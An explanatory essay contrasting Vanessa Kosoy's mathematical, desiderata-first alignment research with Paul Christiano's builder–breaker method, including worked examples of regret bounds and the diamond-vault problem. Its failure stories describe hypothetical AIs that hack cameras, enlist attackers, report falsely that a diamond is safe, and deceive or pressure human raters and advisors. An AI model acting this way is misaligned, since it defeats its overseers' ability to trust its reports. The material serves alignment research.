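# Desiderata-first research in AI alignment: Vanessa Kosoy's method compared with Paul Christiano's builder–breaker method

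## Two orders of work in alignment theory

AI alignment is the problem of building artificial intelligence that pursues the goals its designers or users intend. Much of the work is experimental, with researchers training models, testing them and fixing what goes wrong. Alignment theorists try to find out in advance, by argument or mathematical proof, whether a given way of building an AI would produce a safe one. Theory matters most for systems more capable than their overseers, because the overseers may be unable to check the systems' work and may get no second try after a serious mistake.

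A theorist can write down a condition that would make a system safe and then search for an algorithm that provably meets it, as Vanessa Kosoy does. A theorist can also start with an algorithm that people might use to build advanced AI, look for ways it could go wrong, and change it, as Paul Christiano did in his 2021 work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC).

### Kosoy, Christiano and ARC

Kosoy told Will Petillo in an interview that she has a degree in mathematics and spent years as an algorithm engineer, mostly in computer vision, before turning to alignment. Her forum profile lists her as research lead at CORAL (the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory), director of AI research at the research organisation ALTER, and a doctoral student at the Technion in Israel. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, her funding request to hire a third researcher, lists Kosoy and Alex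 Appel as CORAL's whole team and puts a year's spending at about $400,000. They work on the learning-theoretic agenda, a programme Kosoy set out in 2018 for a mathematical theory of agents. She uses "agent" to mean any system, including a human, that has goals, learns a sophisticated model of the world and uses the model to make long-term plans. The programme takes its name from learning theory, the mathematics of what an algorithm can learn and how much data and computation it needs.

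Christiano led alignment work at OpenAI and left in 2021. He wrote that spring that he left largely to spend more time on conceptual and theoretical questions (Christiano, *AMA*). He runs ARC, a non-profit whose mission is to align future machine learning systems with human interests (METR's profile page, *Paul Christiano*). He was also head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute and recently joined OpenAI's board, according to Patel's podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (2026). ARC's research has changed since 2021. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by Michael Winer of ARC, describes attempts to estimate from a model's internal workings how often it would fail catastrophically, without waiting for a failure to appear in tests.

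Kosoy and Christiano have related backgrounds but disagree about where to begin. Christiano says in MATS's *Paul Christiano* that his doctorate was in statistical learning theory, the field Kosoy builds on, and both sit on boards of the Alignment Journal.

### Byrnes's distinction

The names for the two courses come from Steven Byrnes's post *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* (2021). Byrnes studies the learning algorithms of the human brain as a possible route to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with human-level ability across most tasks). His post explains Kosoy's programme to readers with little mathematics and includes her replies.

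Byrnes calls Kosoy's approach "desiderata-first". A desideratum is a property that a system is required to have, and Kosoy states hers as mathematical conditions. The researcher first looks for conditions that would guarantee the safety of any algorithm meeting them, then for an algorithm and a proof that it meets them. In what Byrnes calls the "algorithms-first" approach, which he considers more common, the researcher starts with a particular algorithm that might plausibly scale up to AGI and then works out how to make it safe.

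The labels are Byrnes's, but Kosoy had already said in 2018 that she starts from desiderata and axiomatic definitions rather than specific algorithms. Byrnes does not name Christiano on the algorithm-first side, where he puts himself and everyone in "prosaic AGI safety", whose algorithm is the deep neural network in roughly its present form. With some hesitation ("at least arguably / partly"), he adds older writing in which AGI is a rational agent with a utility function (a numerical score for outcomes) and the question is what that function should be.

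Christiano still belongs in the algorithm-first group. In November 2016 he published an essay on "prosaic" AGI, meaning AGI built without fundamentally new ideas about intelligence. Morgan S (2026), in an anniversary commentary also titled *Prosaic AI alignment*, credits the essay with starting the prosaic school. Christiano also describes his research as alternating between thinking of a plausible alignment algorithm and a plausible story about how it fails, which is very nearly Byrnes's definition. Algorithm-first work need not be experimental. For example, ARC's 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows, uses thought experiments.

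Byrnes came to think that the order of work matters less than his diagram suggested. A researcher who starts from an algorithm and proves something good about it can call the theorem's conclusion a desideratum. A researcher who starts from desiderata will keep real algorithms and their failures in mind, because a useful condition has to be strong enough to give safety and weak enough for some algorithm to satisfy. In principle, both could arrive at the same theorem, but neither is close. In the meantime, Kosoy may have a precise condition but no practical algorithm, while Christiano may have a practical algorithm without a precise account of what would make it safe.

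### Why Kosoy wants a theory

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a status report on the programme, Kosoy (2023) argues that alignment needs a general mathematical theory of agents. Her main reason is that a proof inside a mathematical model makes its assumptions explicit, whereas an informal argument that a design is safe is a series of plausible steps, any of which may be wrong or hide an assumption. Researchers must then become confident that the assumptions of the proof hold for the real system.

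Kosoy compares her method with cryptography. In a reply to Byrnes, she points out that cryptographers prove a protocol secure on the assumption that, for example, a certain function is hard to invert. They need not list the ways an attacker might try to break it, because the theorem covers every attack within the assumptions. She does not claim that this gives certainty. A provably secure protocol does not protect a user whose password is their birthday, and checking the assumptions of an alignment proof may require physics, cognitive science or evolutionary biology. The comparison is perhaps generous to alignment, since cryptographers' most widely used assumptions have survived decades of attack, and assumptions about how a human overseer behaves have no such record.

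Kosoy thinks experiments alone cannot fill the gap, because without a theory it is very hard to know whether a result from one system will hold for a larger one, or for a different architecture or domain. Her example to Petillo was language models, which learn by imitating human writing. An AI able to defend people against dangerous AIs would need superhuman skill at modelling the world and planning, far beyond anything in the writing it imitated, and it is unclear whether a language model's good behaviour would continue at that level. She has also argued since 2018 that humanity may get only one chance to succeed, in which case nobody can run the most informative experiment beforehand. She does think people can extrapolate well by combining theory with experiment, even where the theory alone cannot produce numbers.

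This argument is awkward for Kosoy's own programme, because her theory does not yet cover deep learning systems, the ones whose behaviour most needs extrapolating. She acknowledged to Petillo that nobody has a good mathematical account of why deep learning works, which is why she does not focus on it. Kosoy hopes other researchers will supply one and that it will fit into her theory.

Kosoy's remaining reason, which is more modest and probably the easiest to accept, is that a theory supplies concepts that help even people who do no calculations. For example, an engineer who knows what heat, work and entropy are will think better about engines, even in casual conversation.

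Kosoy goes further when people ask what some abstract subproblem has to do with alignment. Her argument covers any aspect of agency that nobody understands. An AI that lacks it is probably too weak to protect humanity. If an AI has it, the designers don't know why or how, and the AI is probably unaligned, because alignment is a small target and a large unexplained effect is likely to make them miss. Someone who thinks the target is broad enough that ordinary training usually lands near it has no reason to accept that second step.

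### Regret, priors and realizability

Kosoy wants to prove guarantees about a learner's performance. At each step, the learner takes an action, observes something and receives a reward, a number that scores how well things went. A policy is a rule that sets the next action, or the probability of each action, given everything observed so far. The environment determines how actions lead to observations and rewards, and the learner does not know the environment at the start.

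Suppose that a learner has two options, A and B, each of which gives either one unit of reward or none. One gives a reward 60 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent. The learner considers two hypotheses, that A is better and that B is better. Its prior is the probability it gives each hypothesis before it has seen anything, here one half. If it tries A and gets a reward, Bayes' rule raises the probability that A is better to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.5), or about 0.55. This is a small change, but several hundred tries will usually settle which option is better.

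Regret measures what the learner's initial ignorance costs it. After $T$ steps,

$$R_T = \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{alg}}\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $\pi$ ranges over policies, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over chance in the true environment. In words: the best policy's expected total reward, minus the algorithm's.

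If A is in fact the better option, the best policy picks it every time, for an expected total of 600 units over 1,000 rounds. A learner that picks B 80 times has an expected total of 920 × 0.6 + 80 × 0.5 = 592 units. Its regret is the difference, 8 units, or 0.1 for each time it picked B. Those picks may have been reasonable, because a learner that never tries B may never find out which option is better.

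A regret bound is a proved upper limit on regret, usually as a function of $T$. Its growth rate matters most. A learner that keeps picking the worse option one time in ten, losing 0.1 units each time, has a regret of $0.01T$, so its average loss per step stays at 0.01. A second learner has a proved bound of $\sqrt{T}$. At 10,000 steps, the first learner's regret and the second's bound are both 100. At a million steps, the first has lost 10,000 units and the second at most 1,000, or 0.001 per step. If a bound grows more slowly than $T$, the bound divided by $T$ shrinks towards zero, so the learner eventually does nearly as well, on average, as if it had known the environment from the start.

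Kosoy cares about the exact form of a bound as well as its existence, because "eventually" can be a long time. For example, Kosoy wants to know whether an AI can get enough information to learn human values within a practical period.

She also wants bounds that hold in each environment the learner considers, which statisticians call frequentist guarantees. An agent that only maximises its expected reward under its prior does well on average across those environments but may do badly in the actual one. In Kosoy's example, an agent whose prior gives enough weight to the idea that lifting its left arm leads to ruin will never lift the arm and never learn otherwise. With a short list of hypotheses, the gap between the two kinds of guarantee is small because regret is never negative, so the regret under a hypothesis with a prior probability of one half is at most twice the average. With a very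 long list, a hypothesis may have so little prior probability that a bound on the average hardly constrains the regret under it. Kosoy sees a hint of the stronger guarantee in human history, since evolution selected people for gathering berries and running away from lions, and they turned out to be able to design rockets.

Results of this sort usually rest on realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the learner's hypotheses and has nonzero prior probability. Suppose that the two options in the example swap payoffs every 100 rounds, which neither hypothesis allows for. The learner will keep being wrong a fixed share of the time, and its regret against a policy that follows the schedule will grow in proportion to $T$. A bound proved for steady payoffs is still true, but it does not apply to this environment.

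Outside toy problems, the assumption almost always fails. In the abstract of a November 2025 talk at the University of Sydney, Kosoy attributed the failure to the computational complexity of the world, which exceeds that of any hypothesis a learner can effectively use. Byrnes also notes a circularity, because a complete description of the universe would include the computer running the AI. A similar regress arises when two agents try to model each other, since Alice must simulate Bob simulating Alice. In response, Kosoy and Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory that allows hypotheses to leave part of the world unspecified.

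### From a performance guarantee to a safety guarantee

A regret bound guarantees safety only if a high score on the objective entails that the system is safe. The definition of regret doesn't include safety, so an algorithm with an excellent bound on a bad objective will be very good at doing something bad. Byrnes gives an example, which he calls stupid and unrealistic, where the objective is "don't kill anyone", so a guarantee of a good score is a guarantee of few deaths.

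To put the same idea in numbers, suppose the reward is 1 for every step on which nobody comes to serious harm and 0 for every other step, and some policy would keep everyone safe throughout. Regret then equals the expected number of harmful steps, so a regret bound of 8 over 1,000 steps means that at most 8 harmful steps are expected.

A machine that does nothing might score perfectly on this simple objective, so a usable objective must also reward useful work. Eight harmful steps may also be too many, and the reward has to reflect how bad each harm is. The framework can also handle irreversible disasters, which Kosoy calls traps. A disaster that lowers the reward at every later step produces regret that grows in proportion to $T$, so if an algorithm's regret bound grows more slowly than $T$, its chance of causing such a disaster must approach zero as $T$ grows.

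A less obvious difficulty is choosing which reward the theorem should cover. If the reward is a rating that the user types in, a system can get high ratings by deceiving or pressuring the user, and its regret will be low even though the user is worse off. For safety, the theorem has to bound regret in what the user actually values, which the algorithm cannot observe directly. Kosoy has therefore studied set-ups in which the algorithm may never receive the true reward as a signal. The algorithm has to learn about that reward from what a human does, and the theorem still has to bound its regret in the true reward.

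## Working from a desideratum to a proved algorithm

The steps below reconstruct Kosoy's procedure from her writing, chiefly *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* and her technical papers. The list is not hers, and real projects go back and forth between the steps.

1. Model the situation mathematically. Make strong simplifying assumptions, but keep part of what makes the real problem hard.
2. State the desideratum as an inequality, such as an upper limit on regret.
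3. Test whether any algorithm at all could satisfy the inequality. If none could, change the inequality or add an assumption.
4. Find an algorithm and prove that it satisfies the inequality.
5. Relax the assumptions and try again.
6. Check that the assumptions have not quietly removed the failures that the theorem was supposed to prevent.

Kosoy's programme starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's very simplified model of an ideal agent that considers every computable environment. No computer could run AIXI, so it is useless as a design. But it does have to learn about an unknown world and plan in it, and Kosoy wants to keep that difficulty.

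Testing whether anything could satisfy the inequality may look like a formality. It isn't, because some very natural conditions turn out to be impossible.

### Traps

Suppose a researcher wants regret to grow more slowly than $T$ in every environment the learner considers, and the learner considers just two. Its first action is irreversible. In world 1, choosing action A earns a reward of 1 at every step from then on, and choosing B earns 0. In world 2, the rewards are swapped.

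Let $p$ be the probability that the algorithm chooses A. It has observed nothing yet, so $p$ is the same in both worlds. In world 1 the best policy collects $T$ and the algorithm collects $pT$ on average, so its regret is $(1-p)T$. In world 2 its regret is $pT$. The two add up to $T$:

$$(1-p)T + pT = T$$

So the regret is at least $T/2$ in one of the worlds, which is at least 500 units over 1,000 steps. More computing power or a better learning rule doesn't help, because the first informative observation arrives after the only decision that matters.

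Learning theorists usually avoid this problem in one of two ways, as Kosoy (2019) explains in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*. Some assume that the environment has no traps. Others divide time into episodes and either reset the environment after each one or measure regret in a way that forgives mistakes from earlier episodes. Kosoy points out that algorithms built for sufficiently general problems of this kind keep exploring, so they eventually fall into every trap they encounter. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but not when performing surgery or controlling a spaceship. The theorems are valid, but they fail the last check on the list.

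### The password game

Suppose the researcher rules out traps anyway. A reasonable next attempt is a bound of the form

$$R_T \le c\,K^{a} D^{b}\, T^{g}, \qquad g < 1$$

where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest description of the environment, $D$ is its diameter (roughly, how many steps it takes to get between the two states that are farthest apart, by the best route), and $a$, $b$, $c$ and $g$ are constants. The idea is that regret should depend on how much there is to learn, and for some simpler problems it does.

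Kosoy's counterexample is a terminal with a password. The agent types one bit at a time. A wrong password sends it back to the start, and the right one gives it a reward of 1 per step while it stays logged in. It gets no reward in any other state. There are no traps, because the agent can always start again.

With a 20-bit password, the description consists of some fixed rules plus about 20 bits, and the diameter is also about 20. But there are $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, possible passwords, and each failed attempt rules out only one. On average the search takes about 524,000 attempts, or more than 10 million key presses, while an agent that knew the password would need 20.

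A large enough constant $c$ could make the bound hold for any single password length, so the counterexample depends on how the search grows with length. Going from 20 bits to 40 roughly doubles $K$ and $D$, which multiplies a term such as $K^2D^2$ by about 16, but it multiplies the average number of attempts by about a million. Let $T$ be the length of the average search. For about half of the passwords, the agent is still locked out at time $T$, so its regret is nearly $T$. The proposed bound grows only like a power of the password's length times $T^g$, so it is false for long enough passwords.

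No algorithm could have done better on either counterexample, so the desideratum has to change, not the algorithm. Kosoy places the fault in the way theorists define their guarantees.

For passwords, Kosoy proposes separating the structure of an environment from its random details. The rules of the terminal are structure, which a good learner ought to pick up quickly. The password is random and can be found only by brute force. A revised bound would account for the two separately and would have to allow an exponential term for the random part. In 2023 this was an unproved research direction.

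Kosoy also discusses an easier approach. Ronca and De Giacomo proved results for a related class of environments by assuming that random behaviour has a high probability of reaching every state. This assumption excludes the game, because random typing has about a one-in-a-million chance of hitting a 20-bit password on each attempt. Kosoy thinks their approach is an interesting starting point but clearly not general enough.

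### Handing dangerous steps to a human

The trap example needs a different fix, because the learner cannot safely get the information it needs by itself. In delegative reinforcement learning, the learner can hand any step over to an advisor, who can be a human. The advisor acts, and the learner sees the action and its result.

Kosoy assumes that the learner has a finite list of $N$ hypotheses, one of which is true. Each describes both the environment, with finitely many states and actions, and how the advisor behaves in it. The advisor has to meet two conditions in every state:

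- The advisor never takes an action that destroys long-run value, meaning one that leads into a trap.
- The advisor has a probability of more than $\epsilon$ of taking an action that is optimal in the long run.

The second condition is quite weak. If $\epsilon$ is 0.01, the advisor can be unhelpful 98 per cent of the time, as long as the unhelpful actions are not disastrous.

The algorithm picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, then picks again. Before each action, it checks every hypothesis still in play and delegates to the advisor if, under any of them, the advisor would never take that action in that state. As long as the true hypothesis is still in play, an action that passes this check is one the advisor might really take. The advisor takes only safe actions, so the action cannot lead into a trap. The algorithm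 discards hypotheses whose probability falls very low, and the proof has to allow for a small chance that it discards the true one.

The theorem uses a discounted version of regret. A reward $n$ steps in the future counts for $\gamma^n$ of its value, with $\gamma$ just below 1, so the agent in effect plans over about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. Kosoy also scales regret to lie between 0 and 1, which makes it an average loss per step. For $\gamma$ close enough to 1, under every hypothesis on the list,

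$$\text{regret} < C\left[N^6 \ln N \left(\tfrac{1}{\epsilon} + |\mathcal{A}|\right)(\bar{t}+1)\right]^{1/4}(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$$

where $C$ is a constant, $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $\bar{t}$ measures how costly a non-fatal mistake can be. The loss per step goes to zero as the horizon gets longer, which the trap example had shown to be impossible without help. The number of delegations grows only like the fourth root of the horizon, with high probability, so the advisor handles a shrinking share of the steps.

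The advisor would never choose B in world 1 or A in world 2. At the first step both worlds are still possible, so neither action passes the check and the algorithm delegates. If the advisor chooses A, the algorithm can rule out world 2. It has then avoided the trap and identified the world, with one delegation and no regret.

Always delegating would not be good enough in general. In an environment without traps, an advisor who acts at random meets both conditions (for small enough $\epsilon$), and a learner that always delegates to such an advisor never improves.

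Making the bound on loss per step ten times smaller takes a horizon 10,000 times as long. With 100 hypotheses, the factor that comes from $N^6$ is 1,000, so if $C$ is about 1, the bound guarantees nothing until the horizon passes a trillion steps. The algorithm may do much better than its bound, but Kosoy proved only that the revised desideratum is achievable, not that anyone should build the algorithm. The theorem also doesn't limit running time. The algorithm goes through the hypotheses one by one, which is easy for a short list but infeasible for one rich enough to describe the real world.

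The assumption I would expect a critic to attack is the advisor's reliability "in every state".

That includes any state in which the AI has misled or pressured the advisor. If the AI can talk the advisor into a fatal mistake, the conditions are not met and the theorem provides no guarantee.

### Leaving part of the world unspecified

Delegation still depends on realizability, meaning that the true environment and the true advisor must be among the hypotheses considered. Infra-Bayesianism weakens that requirement by changing what a hypothesis is.

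On the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy gave the example of an endless sequence of bits and the hypothesis that every odd-numbered bit is zero, with the even-numbered bits left open. A single probability distribution can't express this hypothesis, because it has to assign probabilities to the even-numbered bits too. Averaging over many distributions doesn't help, since the average is another distribution. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is instead a set of distributions, in this case every distribution under which the odd-numbered bits are certain to be zero. The set is convex, which means that any mixture of its members is also a member.

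The agent values each action by its expected payoff under the least favourable distribution in the set. A bet that pays 1 if the third bit is zero is worth 1, because that bit is certainly zero under every distribution. A bet that pays 1.5 if the fourth bit is zero is worth 0, because that bit is certainly one under at least one distribution. The agent therefore prefers the first bet. A Bayesian who thought the fourth bit had more than a two-in-three chance of being zero would take the second bet, and would win nothing if something too complex for the Bayesian to model kept setting that bit to one.

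A commenter in the discussion thread *Infra-Bayesianism with Vanessa Kosoy* explains that researchers consider the worst case because they want to prove lower bounds on an agent's performance. A guarantee that holds for every distribution in a set has to hold for the worst one.

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introduction to the theory, shows how the caution can prevent losses. In its example, there are two yes-or-no questions, each with an even chance of either answer. Omega, a very good predictor, chooses which one to ask. Bob, a Bayesian, can bet on the answer, winning $1.10 if he is right and losing $1 if he is wrong. He bets because he thinks he has an even chance of being right, which would give him an average gain of 5 cents. But he would answer both questions correctly only a quarter of the time. The rest of the time, Omega can choose a question he gets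 wrong, so Bob loses 47.5 cents a round on average. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, considers a set of probability distributions that covers every way Omega might choose. Under the worst of these, she would lose money on average by betting, so she declines.

If Omega were choosing at random, Bob would make his 5 cents and Ingrid would miss out, though not necessarily forever. An infra-Bayesian can have many hypotheses, some narrower than others, and learn which of them hold. If random choice is one of Ingrid's hypotheses and it is true, she must start betting to have low regret under that hypothesis.

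Regret needs a new definition to match. Let $w_h(x)$ be the expected reward of action $x$ under the least favourable distribution that hypothesis $h$ allows. The best worst-case value is the highest $w_h(x)$ that any action offers:

$$V_h = \max_x w_h(x)$$

If $h^*$ is the true hypothesis and $r_t$ is the reward in round $t$, the regret after $T$ rounds is

$$R_T = T\,V_{h^*} - \mathbb{E}\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right].$$

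In the bit example, the best worst-case value is 1 per round. An agent that takes the safe bet 1,000 times has no regret, even if all the even bits turn out to be zero and the other bet would have earned 1,500.

A stricter definition of regret would compare the learner with the best action in hindsight, but *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) cites a family of problems in which regret by that standard must grow exponentially with the length of an episode. So here too the stronger desideratum failed and a weaker one replaced it.

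The learner still depends on a form of realizability, because at least one of its hypotheses must be consistent with the real environment. But a partial hypothesis such as "the odd bits are zero" is much easier to get right than a full description of the sequence.

### Regret bounds and efficient algorithms

In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) proved a regret bound for repeated choices of this kind. In each round the learner chooses an option, or "arm", and an adversary chooses the outcome distribution from that arm's set. The learner doesn't know the sets, but it knows that they come from a family with a particular linear structure.

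One of Kosoy's examples is a small city where the learner sets the traffic lights each day. Residents make a fixed number of leisure trips on average, but the split between the beach and the cinema is unpredictable and may depend on the lights. Each hypothesis specifies the average total and leaves the split open. The learner starts with all the hypotheses, finds the one that allows the best worst-case result, and uses the light setting that achieves it until the average outcome rules out a good part of the remaining hypotheses. Then it repeats these steps with the hypotheses that are left.

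This algorithm's regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, but only logarithmically when the gap between hypotheses is clear enough. The bound also depends on the number of dimensions in the hypothesis family and on two measures of its geometry. Kosoy proved that some dependence on both measures is unavoidable.

She also found a limit on how far the assumptions can be relaxed. Her hypotheses fix certain averages exactly. If they set only a minimum or maximum, the problem can become far harder. In one family with $D$-dimensional arms, regret grows at least as fast as $T^{(D-3)/(D-1)}$. For $D = 21$, the exponent is 0.9. Many things people would like an AI to know about the world are inequalities, so the restriction is uncomfortable.

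Appel and Kosoy made the satisfiability test more general. They define a coefficient that measures how much reward a learner must risk losing while it cannot tell the remaining hypotheses apart. If the coefficient shrinks too slowly as the learner's observations become more precise, no algorithm can achieve regret of order $T^p$ with $p$ below 1. If it shrinks quickly enough, and the learner can estimate outcomes well enough, their algorithm achieves regret of this order.

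For the linear problems of the 2024 paper, they kept the $\sqrt{T}$ growth of regret and reduced its dependence on the dimension of the hypothesis family from quadratic to linear. They also covered environments whose state changes within an episode, where they improved the growth of regret from $T^{2/3}$ to $\sqrt{T}$, with $T$ now counting episodes. Over a million episodes, this reduces the factor that depends on $T$ from 10,000 to 1,000.

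Neither paper provides an efficient algorithm. Kosoy's analysis ignored computational complexity, and Appel and Kosoy left open whether any polynomial-time algorithm can match their $\sqrt{T}$ bound for environments with states. (An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.)

Kosoy and Pathak (2026) gave the first efficient algorithm in this line of work in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*. It runs in polynomial time, and its regret over $T$ rounds grows as about $\sqrt{T}$, which is optimal up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm applies only in a narrow setting, where the possible arms and the possible outcomes each form a ball, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations about the average outcome. Kosoy and Pathak also proved that several small generalisations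 of this setting are NP-hard, so they have no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

Kosoy and Pathak's definition of "efficient" requires polynomial running time and regret that grows no faster than $T^{1-\alpha}$ for some fixed $\alpha$ above zero. This bound on regret prevents a learner with an exponentially slow method from qualifying by putting off the hard computation until it has so much data that the running time counts as polynomial in the amount of data. A definition that required only polynomial running time and regret growing more slowly than $T$ would allow this, and so would be too easy to satisfy.

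None of the infra-Bayesian bounds deals with traps. In the bandit problems, the arms and their sets of possible outcomes stay the same whatever the learner does, and in Appel and Kosoy's other setting, each episode starts afresh. Delegative reinforcement learning handles traps, but only for a finite list of fully specified hypotheses. A theorem for an AI acting in the real world would need to cover both irreversible harm and an environment too complex to describe, and its algorithm would need to be fast enough to run.

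## Working from an algorithm to its counterexamples

Christiano starts from an algorithm, and most of the work in his procedure is trying to break it. He most wants to rule out an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction, which he calls "egregiously misaligned". In *My research methodology* (2021), he explains that he rejects an algorithm if he can tell any plausible story in which it leads to such an AI. He also rejects it if it is uncompetitive, roughly meaning that developers who used it would fall behind those who didn't.

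A failure story can be unlikely, as long as it fits everything Christiano knows about the world. He works on the worst case partly because nobody knows what future neural networks will learn, and partly because thinking of one way an algorithm could fail is often quicker than working out what it would do in practice.

His next move depends on where he is stuck:

- If a story is vague, he adds detail. Sometimes the details contradict each other or a known fact, and he drops the story.
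- If he can exclude a story only by assuming something about the world, he states the assumption explicitly.
- If the story survives, he changes the algorithm or looks for a new one.
- If he can't find a failure story, he makes the algorithm more specific, which makes failures easier to find. A precise algorithm with no known failure is ready for experiments.
- If every algorithm fails, he tries to combine the stories into an argument that the problem has no solution. He would count that as a success too.

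In 2021 Christiano put the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story at 25–50 per cent. Even if one were found, he expected only convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to break it, not a proof of safety. He also thought there was perhaps a 50 per cent chance that theory would produce no big insights and only empirical work would matter.

### Three algorithms and their failures

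Christiano's first example uses human feedback. An AI learns to predict what its cameras will show after any sequence of actions, people rate the predicted videos, and the AI searches for actions that lead to highly rated ones. In the failure story, the AI's model of the world is better than the raters'. The AI finds a plan to quietly gather resources, hack the cameras and show people a fiction that looks better than any real outcome. Christiano checks that this story makes sense by filling in details. For example, the AI might change some configuration files, opening a security hole that nobody notices, and send a harmless-looking email that enlists an outside attacker.

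Iterated amplification gives the raters AI assistants that break hard questions into parts and point out consequences the raters would miss. But suppose the AI found its model of the world through a huge search that doesn't break into parts an assistant could handle. The assistants then have no access to the model's predictions about off-screen events, such as what code a computer is running. A developer who uses the model is exposed to the camera hack again, but would be uncompetitive without it.

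Imitative generalization instead searches for a model that people can understand and use to predict the video themselves. Christiano imagined a case where the best model describes the world atom by atom. Adding facts that connect atoms to people or diamonds would complicate the model without improving its predictions, so the search would leave them out.

This last story turned out to be inconsistent, because no computer can run a detailed simulation of a world that includes the computer itself. The same circularity makes realizability fail. In Christiano's repaired version, the AI must describe some of the world in broad terms, but those terms could still be alien to people, and nothing would connect them to human concepts. He judged that this could happen and went back to the algorithm.

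A commenter on Christiano's post compares the loop to a technique from program synthesis. The goal is an algorithm that is safe in every plausible world. The researcher keeps a short list of worlds, finds an algorithm that works in all of them, looks for a new world where it fails, adds that world to the list and repeats. Each step is much easier than considering every world at once.

In program synthesis, however, a precise condition defines failure. Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, liked Christiano's general method but could not see how he decided which failure stories counted. Shah gave an example that seems to apply to any algorithm, in which the designers overlook some circumstance, the model learns a rule that works in every other circumstance, and the overlooked one then arises.

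Christiano replied that he starts from roughly that story, then asks what about the rule and the circumstance gets people killed. He agreed that this takes discretion. Specifying the whole model would be intractable, so he presses for more detail a limited number of times and then accepts that the story is plausible. Shah answered that he couldn't yet reproduce those intuitions, but stressed that he was describing his own difficulty, not judging the method. That difficulty is still a practical problem for anyone else who wants to use the method, because two careful researchers could disagree about whether an algorithm has failed.

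### The guarded diamond

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, present the loop as a game. A builder proposes a training strategy, and a breaker describes a case where it fails. Their example is a vault that protects a diamond with machinery too complicated for people to operate. An AI chooses the actions using a predictor network that forecasts what the camera will show. Some actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine.

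The predictor must represent the tampering in some form, because it could not otherwise forecast the misleading video. The builder therefore adds a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People train the reporter on scenes simple enough that they are sure of the answers. The builder hopes it will also answer honestly about scenes that people cannot judge.

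The breaker supposes that the predictor and the humans both use Bayes nets (networks of variables linked by probabilities), but different ones. The builder wants a "direct translator", a reporter that finds the diamond in the predictor's net and reports its location in human terms. Training might instead produce a "human simulator", which works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer.

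Suppose people answer all 1,000 training questions correctly. The human simulator and the direct translator both get a perfect score, so nothing in the data favours the direct translator, which is the honest reporter. If people make ten mistakes, the human simulator copies them and still scores 1,000, while the direct translator scores 990. After training, the AI steals the diamond in a way no person could detect, and the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

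The builder can object that no real network reasons with a tidy Bayes net. Christiano and colleagues reply that the case is neither contradictory nor physically impossible, so a worst-case strategy has to handle it. They also require the breaker to argue that the model understands the question, that its answer is clearly wrong and that it has the knowledge to answer correctly. A borderline dispute about what counts as tampering wouldn't qualify as a counterexample.

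A small circuit isolates the difficulty. Let $d$ mean that the diamond is present and $h$ that someone has hacked the cameras, with one hack controlling both. Each camera shows a diamond if $d$ or $h$ is true:

| Diamond present ($d$) | Cameras hacked ($h$) | Camera 1 | Camera 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Diamond | Diamond |
| No | Yes | Diamond | Diamond |
| Yes | Yes | Diamond | Diamond |
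| No | No | Empty | Empty |

The first two rows give identical images, so the images alone can't distinguish them. Adding more cameras wouldn't help if the same hack controlled them all. If each camera needed its own hack, a disagreement between them would at least prove that the diamond was gone, because a real diamond would appear on every camera.

Looking inside this circuit doesn't help either, because $d$ and $h$ play exactly the same role in it. The real problem may still be solvable, since real diamonds and real hacks have different causes and effects. It would be useful to know which of those differences the toy circuit leaves out, and whether a reporter could learn to use them.

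### Later rounds

In the next round, the builder tries to get better labels. A human operates the vault, tries to fool other people and then labels the result. If the operator knows of 100 software vulnerabilities and exploits the ninth, an observer may not think to check that one. This strategy defeats a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer, but not one that simulates an observer who checks all 100. That reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

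The builder then uses AI assistants to improve human understanding. The breaker answers that teaching people everything the predictor has learned might take far more computation than training the predictor did, which would make the strategy uncompetitive. Imitative generalization might find a better model with a competitive amount of computation, but that model might contain nothing that people recognise as a diamond.

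Changing the training objective doesn't clearly solve the problem. A penalty on complexity is meant to favour the direct translator, which doesn't need to contain a whole model of human reasoning, but it fails if the predictor's net is so large that translating it is more complicated than simulating a person. A penalty on computation time has a similar problem, although Christiano and colleagues could not rule out a clever dataset that would make it work. They had not found a solution, but hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022, towards either a solution or an understanding of why the problem was hard.

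### Is the breaker too powerful?

Demski (2022), in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, treats the game as cooperative. The builder and breaker are trying to understand the same problem and guard against opposite errors, so the breaker should look for counterexamples that rule out as many similar proposals as possible. Early rounds are informal. If the breaker can find only a minor technical objection, the proposal is ready for a more formal treatment. Terms that keep causing trouble, such as "agent" or "optimization", need precise definitions. Used this way, the method can help a researcher find desiderata.

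Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments that the game encourages people to keep assuming speculative dangers until they are exploring a "tiny and contorted part of solution-space". Turner's example was an AI rewarded for approaching a diamond, which might come to value diamonds or might model the training process and pursue reward. Because the second outcome is possible, a breaker will tend to conclude that simple reinforcement learning cannot work. Turner preferred to ask which training conditions lead to each outcome, and thought that experiments on existing networks could narrow the uncertainty.

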